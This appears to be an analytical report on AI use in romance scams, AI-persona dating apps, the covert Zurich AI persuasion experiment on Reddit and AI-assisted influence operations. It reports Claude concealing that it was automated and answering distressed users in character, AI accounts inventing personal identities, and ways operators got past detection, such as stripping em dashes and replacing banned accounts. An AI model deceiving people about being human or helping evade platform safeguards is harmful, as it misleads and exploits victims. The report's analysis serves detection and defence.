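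A product from the other set, SCRM Champion, puts conversations from 15 platforms on one screen and offers automatic replies. It was designed to show whether another user in the same network had already contacted a target, which would prevent clashes like the one between Chatterbox's two Alexes. The software also tracks emotional changes in targets' replies and lets users pass a target's record to a colleague.

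In 2024 somebody apparently connected with 007TG, the developer of SCRM Champion, advertised for an engineer to build the software. The advertiser wanted a tool that translated each message into the target's language and back, presumably so that the sender could spot a bad translation, and a way to have a person check the text before it went out. The finished product may have lacked some of these features. Still, developers of such software apparently thought that a mistranslated message could lose a sale, including in the early stages.

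Other tools from 007TG limited the damage when a platform banned an account. One transferred the data from banned accounts, which would let a worker continue the same conversations under a new identity. Another gave each account a separate internet address, so that a platform that discovered one was less likely to find the rest. But gangs that used these tools depended on a single supplier. In December 2025, 007TG announced that hackers had compromised its servers, and it closed everything down.

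### Why specialists take over for the payment

Insiders in all 145 interviews said that senior specialists handle the final extraction. Gressel and colleagues explain that this stage is short but decisive, and that an error there could waste weeks of work. This division of labour doesn't necessarily mean that criminals think errors are tolerable in the earlier stages.

In an invented example, a gang contacts 10,000 people. Five hundred start a real conversation, 20 reach the handover, and five of those pay $20,000 each. The gang earns $100,000, so the average value of a target rises from $10 at first contact to $200 in conversation and $5,000 at the handover.

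| Stage | Targets | Average value of each | Cost of losing a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 10,000 | $10 | $10,000 |
| Trust-building | 500 | $200 | $10,000 |
| Final extraction | 20 | $5,000 | $10,000 |

Losing one target to a mistake at the handover costs as much as losing 500 at first contact. But clumsiness that loses a tenth of the targets at any stage costs $10,000, so early errors can be just as likely to end a conversation and just as expensive in total, even though each one costs almost nothing.

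The calculation also implies that a gang would put its few skilled workers at the last stage, even if targets were equally unforgiving at every stage. Somebody who can raise the success rate by a tenth adds $10,000 at any stage, but has to handle only 20 conversations to do so at the last one. Early losses are also easier to replace. Workers can replace a thousand lost contacts by sending roughly another thousand opening messages, but to replace two targets lost at the handover, they have to start 50 more courtships.

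Insiders gave other reasons for keeping people in charge of the final stage. The specialist has to read the victim's mood, improvise when the victim resists, and work with the fake platform and the money launderers. A gang presumably also wants to keep coerced workers away from the money, because they have good reason to steal or escape.

Criminals do take precautions before the payment stage. One trafficking survivor played a woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. The gang had chosen that job because it suggested financial independence and because most men wouldn't ask many questions about it. Fewer questions mean fewer chances for the scammer to contradict the story. Workers also follow scripts and go through weeks of training, and for a video call they may use face-swapping software or bring in a stand-in. The interviews are good evidence that a fatal error does more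 damage near the payment, but they don't show that targets forgive more before it.

### Date Bait

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a more automated scam, which the company calls "Date Bait". It very likely ran from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia. The operators used social media to advertise an expensive dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.

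The advertisements led to an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man to choose from a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram with a promotional code. There, people using ChatGPT shared the work with automated software. The receptionist grew more romantic and sexually explicit, and offered access to a dating platform. The platform showed profiles of available women and a stream of congratulations to fictitious customers.

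A "mentor", a human worker who used ChatGPT to write and translate messages, then pressed the target to complete a series of paid "missions". The target might buy a VIP card, support a woman in a competition or put down a hotel deposit, and each payment was larger than the last. Finally the scammers invented fees to extract one big sum, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they told a victim to pay 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200, to correct a data-processing error in the dating system. Once a victim had sent as much as he could, the scammers blocked him.

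As in the compounds, people took charge when money came up. AI still wrote many of the messages at that stage, so the operators evidently trusted its wording, but a person decided what to send and how hard to push. An account in ThePrint of scam farms in Thailand, Myanmar and Cambodia lists similar roles under the heading "Developers, receptionists & killers", which suggests that more than one gang divides the work this way.

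The receptionist is also an easy part for a model. Customers expect an agency's receptionist to follow a script and to know little about them, so a standard answer that would seem cold from a girlfriend seems ordinary. Changing personas also reduces the need for consistency. A single persona that sends 200 messages has 19,900 pairs of messages that could contradict each other, while two personas that send 100 each have a total of 9,900 such pairs, about half as many. The mentor only needs to know what the target has said and how much they have paid.

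Staged payments further reduce what scammers lose when a target quits. A man who gives up at the third mission has already paid for two, whereas a target who leaves the compounds' version of the scam before the handover has usually paid nothing.

OpenAI based its figures for the scale of Date Bait on what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. They appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and scammers who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate. The figures also don't include how many men became suspicious or at what point they left, which would show how well the automated receptionist performed.

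The operators made their most revealing mistakes in their requests to ChatGPT, which OpenAI could see but the targets could not. They had ChatGPT write daily reports that listed each victim, the staff assigned to him and his "kill" value, meaning the sum they hoped to extract at the end. A few users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned the accounts, but does not report what first led it to them or whether the scam continued with another company's model.

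### Dating apps full of AI personas

In the largest documented case, AI held most of the conversations without a worker approving each message. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that built more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people, and its model Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages.

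That is an average of at most 94 messages per person, or about seven a day. Since one user could match with several personas, many conversations must have been shorter. They were probably closer in length to the week on WhatsApp than to a courtship of several months.

Claude had instructions never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photographs or video calls, and to lead each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Another company's model scored the attractiveness of faces and wrote short replies for human workers to choose from. An image model made the pictures.

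About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and follow on social media. These workers did what Claude could not, and their presence made the app look authentic. When no worker was free, the software played a recorded "video" instead. If matches were random, someone with four matches would have a 68% chance of meeting at least one real person. A user who saw that person on video might reasonably conclude the app was genuine and stop checking the other three.

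#### What failed

Anthropic gives no count of forgotten names, contradictions or conversations that ended in suspicion. Claude stayed in character in almost all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Some users must still have suspected a bot, because the studio's software kept track of those who did. Anthropic does not report how many there were, what the studio did about them or whether they left.

The failure Anthropic describes is in its own safeguards. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges. In a few of the sampled cases, including some where users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

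Anthropic does not say what first drew its attention to the operation, and it mentions no complaint from a user. Most of the accounts came through Chinese resellers of access to AI models, and Anthropic says its general systems for detecting account abuse often catch such accounts. It may therefore have detected the studio through the way it bought access, before noticing anything in the conversations.

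Discovery then affected the whole network. The studio had varied the code of its apps so that Apple and Google would not link them, but thousands of personas depended on the same model, so their exposure was linked through its supplier. If a user had unmasked one persona, the studio would have lost at most one customer. Anthropic, however, banned the accounts it attributed to the operation, including those of the studio's employees, and gave its findings to other AI companies and the app stores.

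#### Charging by the message

Messages and matches used up a user's quota, and users bought more with coins in the app. The studio could therefore earn money from any turn without the conversation leading to a final payment, even if the next turn ended it.

Errors lose a scam much less money if it collects payments throughout the conversation. If an AI persona makes an error in one message out of twenty, and one error in ten ends the scam, a scam that collects everything at turn 200 earns on average 37% of what it would if no errors ended it. A scam that charges equally for every turn earns 63%, because conversations that fail have already brought in money. Over 1,000 turns, the figures are under 1% and about 20%. A criminal with an unreliable model would therefore do better to take frequent small payments than to wait for one large transfer.

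### Dropping doubtful targets

Few first contacts become long conversations. *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (DVB, 2026), an investigation by the Associated Press and the documentary series *Frontline*, describes how Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil worked after traffickers took him to a scam centre in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old woman from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show that he targeted some 50,000 in a month. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* identifies the software his captors made him use as KT, one of the tools C4ADS analysed.

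If Koorimannil kept 100 conversations going and each lasted the full four days, he could complete 750 in a 30-day month, or 1.5% of the 50,000. Nearly everybody else must have been filtered out after an opening message or a brief exchange, where a mistake wasted a few seconds of his work.

Workers also deliberately drop targets who have little money, reply rarely, fail to form a bond or keep expressing doubts, according to the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed. They mostly do this during first contact and early trust-building, before they have spent much time on the target.

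Filtering out wary people early can greatly increase the share of conversations that last. Suppose 1,000 people reply to a worker whose messages contain an error one time in twenty. Each error has a one in fifty chance of ending the conversation if the person is one of 100 who are trusting, and a one in five chance if they are one of the other 900, who are more wary. With no filtering, 20% of the conversations would last 200 turns. If the worker first drops everyone who expresses repeated doubts, and this removes 80% of the wary people and 10% of the trusting ones, 270 conversations remain, and 36% of those would last 200 turns.

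The worker would write no better in the second case, but would seem more successful because the audience had changed. By the time a victim has been in a scam for a month, the criminals have filtered out many of the people who would have objected. Reports of victims who overlook glaring mistakes therefore don't show how most people would react.

In this example, filtering reduces the number of lasting conversations from about 203 to 98, because it also drives away some wary people who would have stayed. That makes sense when a worker's time is limited. Gressel and colleagues likewise say that building trust takes too much labour to spend on poor prospects. If a model can hold another conversation with almost no extra labour, criminals have less reason to drop doubtful people. They might reach more victims that way, but their models would also get more awkward questions, and more targets might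 report them.

A failed conversation does the gang little harm only if the target leaves quietly. A target who complains to WhatsApp may get the account banned, and the gang then loses the account's other conversations unless it has software to move them. Some scams also can't draw on 50,000 strangers. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a forced worker named Okindo describes posing as a wealthy investor to American estate agents, whom he found through their advertisements on property websites. He approached dozens a week, and his bosses wanted at least two deposits a day. If he approached 50 agents a week, even ten deposits would require one in five to pay. A quota like that makes every conversation matter, which may help explain why Okindo called ChatGPT the scammers' most-used AI tool.

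### Victims who doubt and stay

Filtering removes people who show their doubts early. Others start to doubt only after they have sent money or grown fond of the persona, and their doubts may not be enough to make them leave.

Criminals prepare for the checks that a sensible person would make. A victim who is unsure about an investment platform might try to withdraw some money. Suppose she thinks fraud and honesty are equally likely, and expects an honest platform always to pay out and a fraudulent one to pay out only one time in five. A successful withdrawal should then lower her estimate of fraud from 50% to about 17%. But the gangs that Gressel and colleagues studied often allow small withdrawals to pass this test, so the payment is almost worthless as evidence. A face-swapped video call defeats another reasonable check, which is asking to see the person. After checks like these seem to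 succeed, the victim may read a contradiction in the persona's story as forgetfulness.

Later, the money already on the platform becomes a reason to continue. Suppose her account shows $50,000 and the platform demands a $5,000 fee to release it. On the sums alone, paying seems worthwhile if she thinks there is more than a 10% chance of getting the money, so she could pay even if she is 85% sure it's a fraud.

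The scammer can then keep demanding fees. Suppose she is 50% sure of fraud at the first fee, and every new fee doubles the odds. She is 67% sure at the second, 80% at the third and 89% at the fourth, so she pays all four. She refuses only at the fifth, when she is 94% sure and has lost another $20,000. People also tend to stick with something because of what they have already put into it, even when they can't get it back, so some would keep paying longer than this calculation suggests.

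Scammers say things that fit this reasoning. In a scam that promised people earnings for trivial online tasks, OpenAI found that when targets hesitated, the scammers warned that they would lose what they had earned unless they paid in. Those who paid got a series of excuses for why they couldn't withdraw their money yet. But some targets were highly sceptical, and others stopped replying, which led a "mentor" to write and ask why. OpenAI concluded that probably few people had paid. Targets who hadn't paid had only imaginary earnings to lose and no affection for the scammers, so doubt was often enough to end the scam.

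People may stay in a romance scam because they enjoy the company. One participant in the WhatsApp experiment described the AI as pleasant company and "almost addictive". Someone who uses a dating app to talk about an illness may get comfort from the replies even while wondering who or what is writing them. Admitting the truth would mean losing the relationship as well as the money. This may explain why some people accept an excuse that would not convince a friend who read the same messages.

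Scammers try to keep targets away from outsiders, who have neither money nor affection at stake. Moving a target to a private messaging app gives the platform where they met less chance to intervene. In an operation OpenAI calls "False Witness", also described in the 2026 report, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud. They produced fake confidentiality agreements to discourage clients from seeking help elsewhere.

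The supposed lawyers approached people who already knew they had been defrauded. They promised to charge nothing until they had recovered all of the money, then asked for consultation fees and deposits to activate an account. These requests plainly contradicted the promise, and requests for money are what a fraud victim should be most careful about. The scammers' messages suggest that some clients nevertheless lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not confirm it. Anyone who wanted to recover the first loss had a strong reason to explain the contradiction away.

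## AI accounts in a Reddit debate forum

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, without the members or moderators knowing. Accounts in a public forum leave their old messages where anyone can read them, whereas a scammer can move on to a new target who knows nothing of the last one.

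Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes the poster reconsider, the poster awards it a "delta". The researchers used deltas to measure how often their accounts changed someone's mind.

The experiment falls between a single persuasive message and a campaign. A comment could win a delta on its own, and the accounts rarely tried twice with the same person. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed an archive of the AI comments that the moderators released, and counted 1,532 comments in 1,515 discussions. When a comment failed, the account tried another discussion. But each account also built up a public history, so a suspicious reader could compare its claims from December and February.

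### How the accounts wrote

The team's draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes how the accounts worked. Software skipped any post that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, the model saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The "community aligned" condition used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained further on comments that had won deltas. The generic and personalised conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

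For each post, the software generated sixteen replies and had a model choose the best in a knockout tournament. It posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful, so the results reflect the work of people as well as models, as with Chatterbox's conversations with scammers.

### Deltas won

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts in the period the draft covers. The researchers discarded posts that were no longer online and reported results for the remaining 478.

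| Source of the comment | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human members | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI comments won deltas three to almost seven times as often as the human ones. The researchers also compared the AI comments with those of "experts", members who had earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised comments did better than 98% of these experts, and the community-aligned ones did better than 75%.

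Personalisation added only 1.2 percentage points to the generic rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the laboratory finding that tailoring an argument to the listener adds little to its persuasiveness. Training a model on the forum's successful comments seems to have made it less persuasive, but the comparison is uncertain because it involves different models.

The missing posts are a serious problem because they make up more than half of the sample, and people may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly. In the worst case, none of the discarded comments won a delta. If each condition also lost the same share of comments, the AI rates would fall to about 8%, 8% and 4%, which are still above the human rate. The accounts' public totals suggest a similar range. Jaidka and Ahmed report 6 to 12 deltas per account. If that applies to the 13 accounts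 that stayed active, they won 78 to 156 deltas on about 1,500 to 1,700 comments, or roughly 5% to 10%.

It is also unclear what the comparison with human commenters measures. The software chose which posts to answer and picked the best of sixteen replies, while the human figure includes people who quickly wrote a single sentence. The comparison with experts addresses part of this objection, but not another that the programmer Willison (2025) raised in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The planned instructions allowed the models to invent a persona and past experiences, so the result may only show that commenters who can make up personal stories are more persuasive than those who stick to the truth.

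Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, criticises the researchers for not controlling for bots, trolls or how the forum's reward system works. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) points out that some of the supposedly human comments may have been written with help from AI. The researchers credited a human comment with any delta awarded later in the exchange it started, which favoured the humans.

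The draft is good evidence that AI comments, selected by software and checked by a person, can persuade people who don't know AI is involved, but poor evidence for any particular ratio of AI to human persuasiveness. A delta also records what someone said in a forum for people willing to change their minds, and nobody asked the posters a month later whether they still held the new view.

### Invented identities

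The accounts often argued from invented personal experiences. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that described itself as a male survivor of statutory rape and another that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A third, named "genevievestrome", criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man". Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the comments and found that 43% claimed some identity in the first person.

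If the 13 active accounts wrote nearly all the comments, each made about 50 such claims, which form 1,225 pairs that could contradict each other. The process described in the draft paper has no step that showed the model the account's earlier comments. The WhatsApp agent carried a summary from one day to the next, but these accounts apparently had only the researcher who read each comment for harm to keep their stories consistent.

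None of the press reports identifies an account that contradicted its own earlier comments, though it would be surprising if none had. Jaidka and Ahmed's analysis could not have detected such a contradiction, because it labelled each comment separately.

In a comment that Willison quotes, an account called "markusruscht" wrote that his wife's parents had immigrated from El Salvador and, a few lines later, that her mother was born just inside the United States. The two claims seem to conflict, though both could be true if the mother grew up in El Salvador and then came back. A reader who noticed the conflict might have supplied that explanation unprompted.

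Most readers had little chance to compare two comments from the same account. According to Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the researchers said their accounts posted about 10 to 15 times a day, in a forum that averages 7,000 posts a day. Someone who read a hundred random posts daily would see one of the AI comments every five or six days, and one from any given account about once every ten weeks. A reader would normally have had to open an account's history to find a contradiction, and few people do that when a stranger's comment seems reasonable.

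### The accounts Reddit caught

The researchers told the forum that they had started with 34 accounts and that 21 had been shadow-banned within two weeks. A shadow ban hides an account's posts from other users. The other 13 (38%) carried on. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the company had identified most of the accounts before the experiment became public.

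Reddit has not explained how it detected the accounts. Bans this early suggest that its systems reacted to signs common in new fake accounts, such as how they are registered or how soon they start posting, though the writing may also have played a part.

The risk of a ban must have fallen sharply after that. If the 13 remaining accounts had still faced a 62% chance of a ban every two weeks, there would have been less than a 2% chance that any of them would last another 14 weeks. Either those accounts differed from the others from the start, or Reddit's checks are less likely to catch an account once it has a history of ordinary activity. An operator can get past such checks by opening more accounts than it needs.

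Reddit banned 21 of the accounts without discovering the experiment that connected them to the other 13. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company learned of the experiment only after it was over, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The forum's users don't seem to have recognised the remaining accounts as AI either. The draft paper reports that nobody raised concerns that AI had written the comments, which collected over 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. But the researchers could see only what people wrote to them or posted publicly, so they couldn't know how many members, if any, suspected a bot and ignored the comment.

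Taken together, the comments had a recognisable style. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 93% of them contradicted or corrected the other person and 75% cited an outside source, both far higher rates than earlier studies found in human comments on the forum. Because they did not compare AI and human comments from the same discussions, some of the difference may come from the topics. An investigator with all 1,532 comments could notice this pattern, but someone who read only one would just have seen a confident argument with a source.

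### How the experiment came to light

The experiment became public because the researchers disclosed it. As planned, they wrote to the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after they had finished collecting data. One moderator told The Atlantic that the moderators asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish, and that the researchers refused. The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on April 26, and Reddit then banned all the accounts used in it.

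Detection ended 21 of the accounts without ending the experiment. The other 13 might have been caught eventually, or might have continued for years. An influence operation would not have written to the moderators, and its accounts would have had to push one side of an issue. The accounts in this experiment argued against whatever view each post's author held, so readers had no common political message to notice.

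### Consent and the forum's rules

The forum's members had not agreed to take part in research, and the forum bans undisclosed AI comments. The researchers admitted breaking that rule, but argued that the question was important enough to justify it and that people who know about an experiment don't behave as they would with a real manipulator.

In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. Trust can suffer even if no one detects a bot while it is posting, because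 members now know that 13 accounts fooled them for months and have a reason to doubt every sincere story from a stranger.

The guesses about post authors' age, ethnicity and politics drew separate objections. The moderators said in a statement quoted by Search Engine Journal that the ethics committee had reviewed a plan to use arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalised ones without consulting it again. The draft's figures show no clear benefit from this profiling.

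Researchers can test some hidden persuasion with consent, as they did in the eight-week experiment with a purpose-built assistant. But those participants knew they might see persuasive material, so the Zurich team's argument has some merit. It supports the value of the data better than it supports the decision not to ask the moderators. The team could have asked them without alerting every member, though the moderators say they would have refused.

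### The university's response and the unpublished paper

The draft paper says the university's ethics committee approved the study, but the university says the committee only gave advice. In Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025), a university spokeswoman said the committee had called the study exceptionally challenging in April 2024. It had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers did not follow it.

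When the moderators complained, the university formally warned the study's leader but defended the project, telling them the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. After the public criticism, it promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the study only afterwards, and that responsibility therefore lies with the researchers.

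The researchers eventually apologised, decided not to publish, and said they had permanently stopped using the data. They took the draft offline, though Retraction Watch kept a copy. The moderators' archive contains the accounts' comments but doesn't record which model or condition produced each one. Outsiders can therefore search it for contradictions in the accounts' stories, but can't recalculate the delta rate for each condition.

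## Mass posting through networks of fake accounts

Unlike the Reddit experiment, most influence operations use many accounts to make one position look popular. Investigators can search for the resulting repetition.

### Refusals posted as tweets

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) found a network of fake accounts by searching Twitter (now X) for the phrase "as an ai language model". ChatGPT often used these words when it declined a request, and the network's software had posted the refusals as tweets.

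The search covered October 2022 to April 2023 and returned 9,112 accounts. Most accounts in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. But 1,140 of the accounts found linked to three suspicious news sites. The researchers named this network fox8 after one of the sites, fox8.news. Its accounts used stolen selfies, followed one another and mainly promoted cryptocurrency.

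The accounts' recent tweets included 1,205 refusals, about one per account and probably less than 1% of what they had posted. The other tweets showed few signs of automation. Botometer, a program that scores how automated an account looks, rated nearly all the accounts as human. GPTZero, a detector of AI-written text, put the probability of AI authorship near zero even for the refusals. OpenAI's detector did better on a test set that was half bots, but it also flagged 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

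Any reader could recognise a refusal as a sign of AI, but each such tweet exposed only one account. The researchers used the shared websites to connect the accounts to one another, an example of linked exposure. They may have missed part of the network, because their count excludes any fox8 account that never posted or shared the phrase.

Yang and Menczer expected operators to fix the problem easily by filtering out such phrases or switching to open models without safeguards. They called fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg", since other operators might be more careful.

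### Editing out the em dashes

Operators now try to remove subtler signs of AI. Many readers associate the em dash, a long dash, with chatbots. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes a user, probably in Russia, who used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics. The user asked it to write like a human journalist and sometimes to leave out em dashes. Somebody deleted the em dashes from ChatGPT's version of one article, which garbled the text, but a Ghanaian news site still published it.

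A second operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. It published an article almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but with the em dashes removed. Such editing may fool readers, but OpenAI can still recognize the text by comparing the published article with what its model wrote.

The Rudnev operation also made mistakes that better wording could not have fixed. Its accounts complained about the case under a *Rolling Stone Argentina* Instagram post promoting a musician, and another user replied, "eh????". The operation ran six Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets. It registered all six within two days, and Facebook's public information showed that people in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan managed four of them.

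### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates how far influence operations spread on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no sign of spreading beyond it |
| 2 | Several platforms but no significant pick-up by real communities, or several communities on one platform |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
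| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat its message |
| 6 | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

The scale measures how far an operation's content spreads, not whether it persuades people, and a single success can raise the rating a lot. Typical Facebook posts from the Rudnev operation drew fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites had carried some of its articles.

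Operators can also inflate the evidence of a campaign's reach. In the case OpenAI calls "Sneer Review", two TikTok videos received 25,000 likes in total. But the network had used ChatGPT to write many of the comments on its own posts, so OpenAI warned that the likes might be fake too. In another case, OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) lowered an operation's earlier rating from Category 3 to 2. The first rating had relied on apparent partnerships between the operation and British websites. Later research showed that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to add their material without the sites' knowledge.

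Most ratings have been low. None of the first five operations that OpenAI disclosed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that an operation built around a fake think tank received the first Category 5 rating in October 2026.

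### China's "cyber special operations"

OpenAI learned of the largest operation in its February 2026 report because a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement repeatedly asked the chatbot to polish status reports about it. The user called the work "cyber special operations", a term for covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party and foreign opponents. The status reports described 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in other provinces and thousands of fake accounts. The teams mostly ran their own AI models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen, so no outside supplier could monitor what they generated.

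According to the user, one unit made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or less than 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. That is weak for a state campaign with a large staff, but most posts by ordinary people would also get fewer than that. The figure doesn't show how many posts reached a smaller audience.

OpenAI could examine one campaign more closely. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an effort to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and became Japan's prime minister later that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to edit a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help.

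OpenAI's investigators searched for a hashtag from the progress report that meant "right-wing symbiont". They found a YouTube channel whose videos had at most four views each after a month. Most of the posts they found on X and the art site Pixiv had no reactions, and the most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views. In November, accounts posting the same memes used a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag. The first version was awkward, but so few people saw it that the mistake can't have hurt the campaign much.

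The user also reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within the first few days.

### Detection or lack of an audience

The removals probably hurt the Takaichi campaign, but they can't explain why a video that stayed online for a month had four views. The surviving posts suggest that the campaign would have reached few people even if the platforms had removed nothing. But OpenAI probably missed some of the campaign's posts, and those on the removed accounts might have done better.

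Another case in the same report shows how much a tweet's reach depends on the account that posts it. In an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user generated content for Rybar, a pro-Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel. The user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. One had over 150,000 views, and another had 57.

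The account with the most views had over 600,000 followers, while the one with the fewest views had 827. The larger account got at least 2,600 times as many views. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed, but they came from the same prompt, so writing quality is unlikely to explain such a large gap. OpenAI also concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI.

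Nimmo had made a similar point about OpenAI's first published cases. He said in an article on Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators write more and translate better but doesn't solve their main problem, distribution.

Detection may keep an operation's audience small even when it misses many of the accounts, because an account needs time to gain followers and one that a platform removes after three days doesn't get it. An operator can replace an account with 827 followers fairly easily, but losing one with 600,000 would be a serious setback, much as it is for a scammer to lose a victim who is close to paying.

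Some of the operators' tactics didn't need an audience. They claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, hoping that X's automated systems would restrict his account. They also said they had made dozens of accounts resembling his, so that people searching for him would find the fakes. OpenAI found that X had restricted the real account and that searches returned several imitations, but it could not confirm that the complaints had caused the restriction.

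The same goes for comments meant to drown out other people. In a case called "High Five", the operators wrote in their prompts that they wanted to flood the comment sections of Facebook posts. None of the comments OpenAI found had reached ten replies, likes or shares. But a flood can push genuine comments out of sight even if nobody replies to it, and OpenAI judged that this one had been partly successful at best.

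The status reports on the Chinese operations claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up after harassment. If that is true, measures of public engagement understate the harm. Three of the accounts the operations targeted, including Hui Bo's, were still active at the end of November 2025.

A lack of audience therefore better explains the weak results against Takaichi, and frequent removals probably contributed to it. Neither ended the wider programme. In August 2023, Meta publicly attributed a Chinese network called Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the US Justice Department accused Chinese police officers of similar harassment the same year. The work continued more than two years later, and one of the user's reports described a website that OpenAI had already linked to Spamouflage in 2024. Removing an account or naming the people behind it leaves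 a state agency's staff and budget in place, and employees who report on how much they post may have reason to keep posting even when few people read it.

### Accounts made to be thrown away

Some operators seem to expect to lose nearly every account. Ichikawa, Sugano and colleagues (2026), in *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential*, studied posts on X from May 2024 to March 2026 that the platform had labelled as Japanese. They found 734,173 accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese and mostly posted texts that several accounts repeated. These accounts had made about 495 million posts.

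When the researchers checked, X had suspended 96.8% of the accounts. The typical account made its last post 1.8 days after its first. If every account lasted that long, an operator would have to open about 560 new ones a day to keep 1,000 active.

Suspensions removed almost every account but did not stop the posting. Daily posts from these accounts rose from 85,000 on May 24, 2025, to 953,000 on May 25, and kept rising into July.

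Only 0.038% of the posts made political claims, while about 23% offered easy money and about 30% were phrases with no identifiable message. These accounts are therefore evidence of how cheaply spammers can replace the accounts they lose, but not of how well state propaganda works. X had suspended every account that posted mainly political claims, so running a political network this way may be harder.

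The accounts also drew little reaction from outsiders. The researchers could trace reactions only for posts that had at least 1,000 of them, and most of those reactions came from the same group of accounts. The exceptions were some posts with sexual or illicit material, which got about 40% of their reactions from outside the Chinese-language accounts.

Accounts commonly disguised repeated posts in simple ways. One wording appeared in 65.6 million posts, but only 2,327 of them matched it exactly before the researchers removed emoji, links, account names and similar additions. A language model could reword the sentence itself, and Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss accounts that used one this way.

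### How one account leads to others

Different wording does not hide every connection between accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that probably originated in China. In one, "Data Center Bandwagon", operators posing as Americans posted complaints that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The operators probably worked for a private technology company that had provincial governments as clients.

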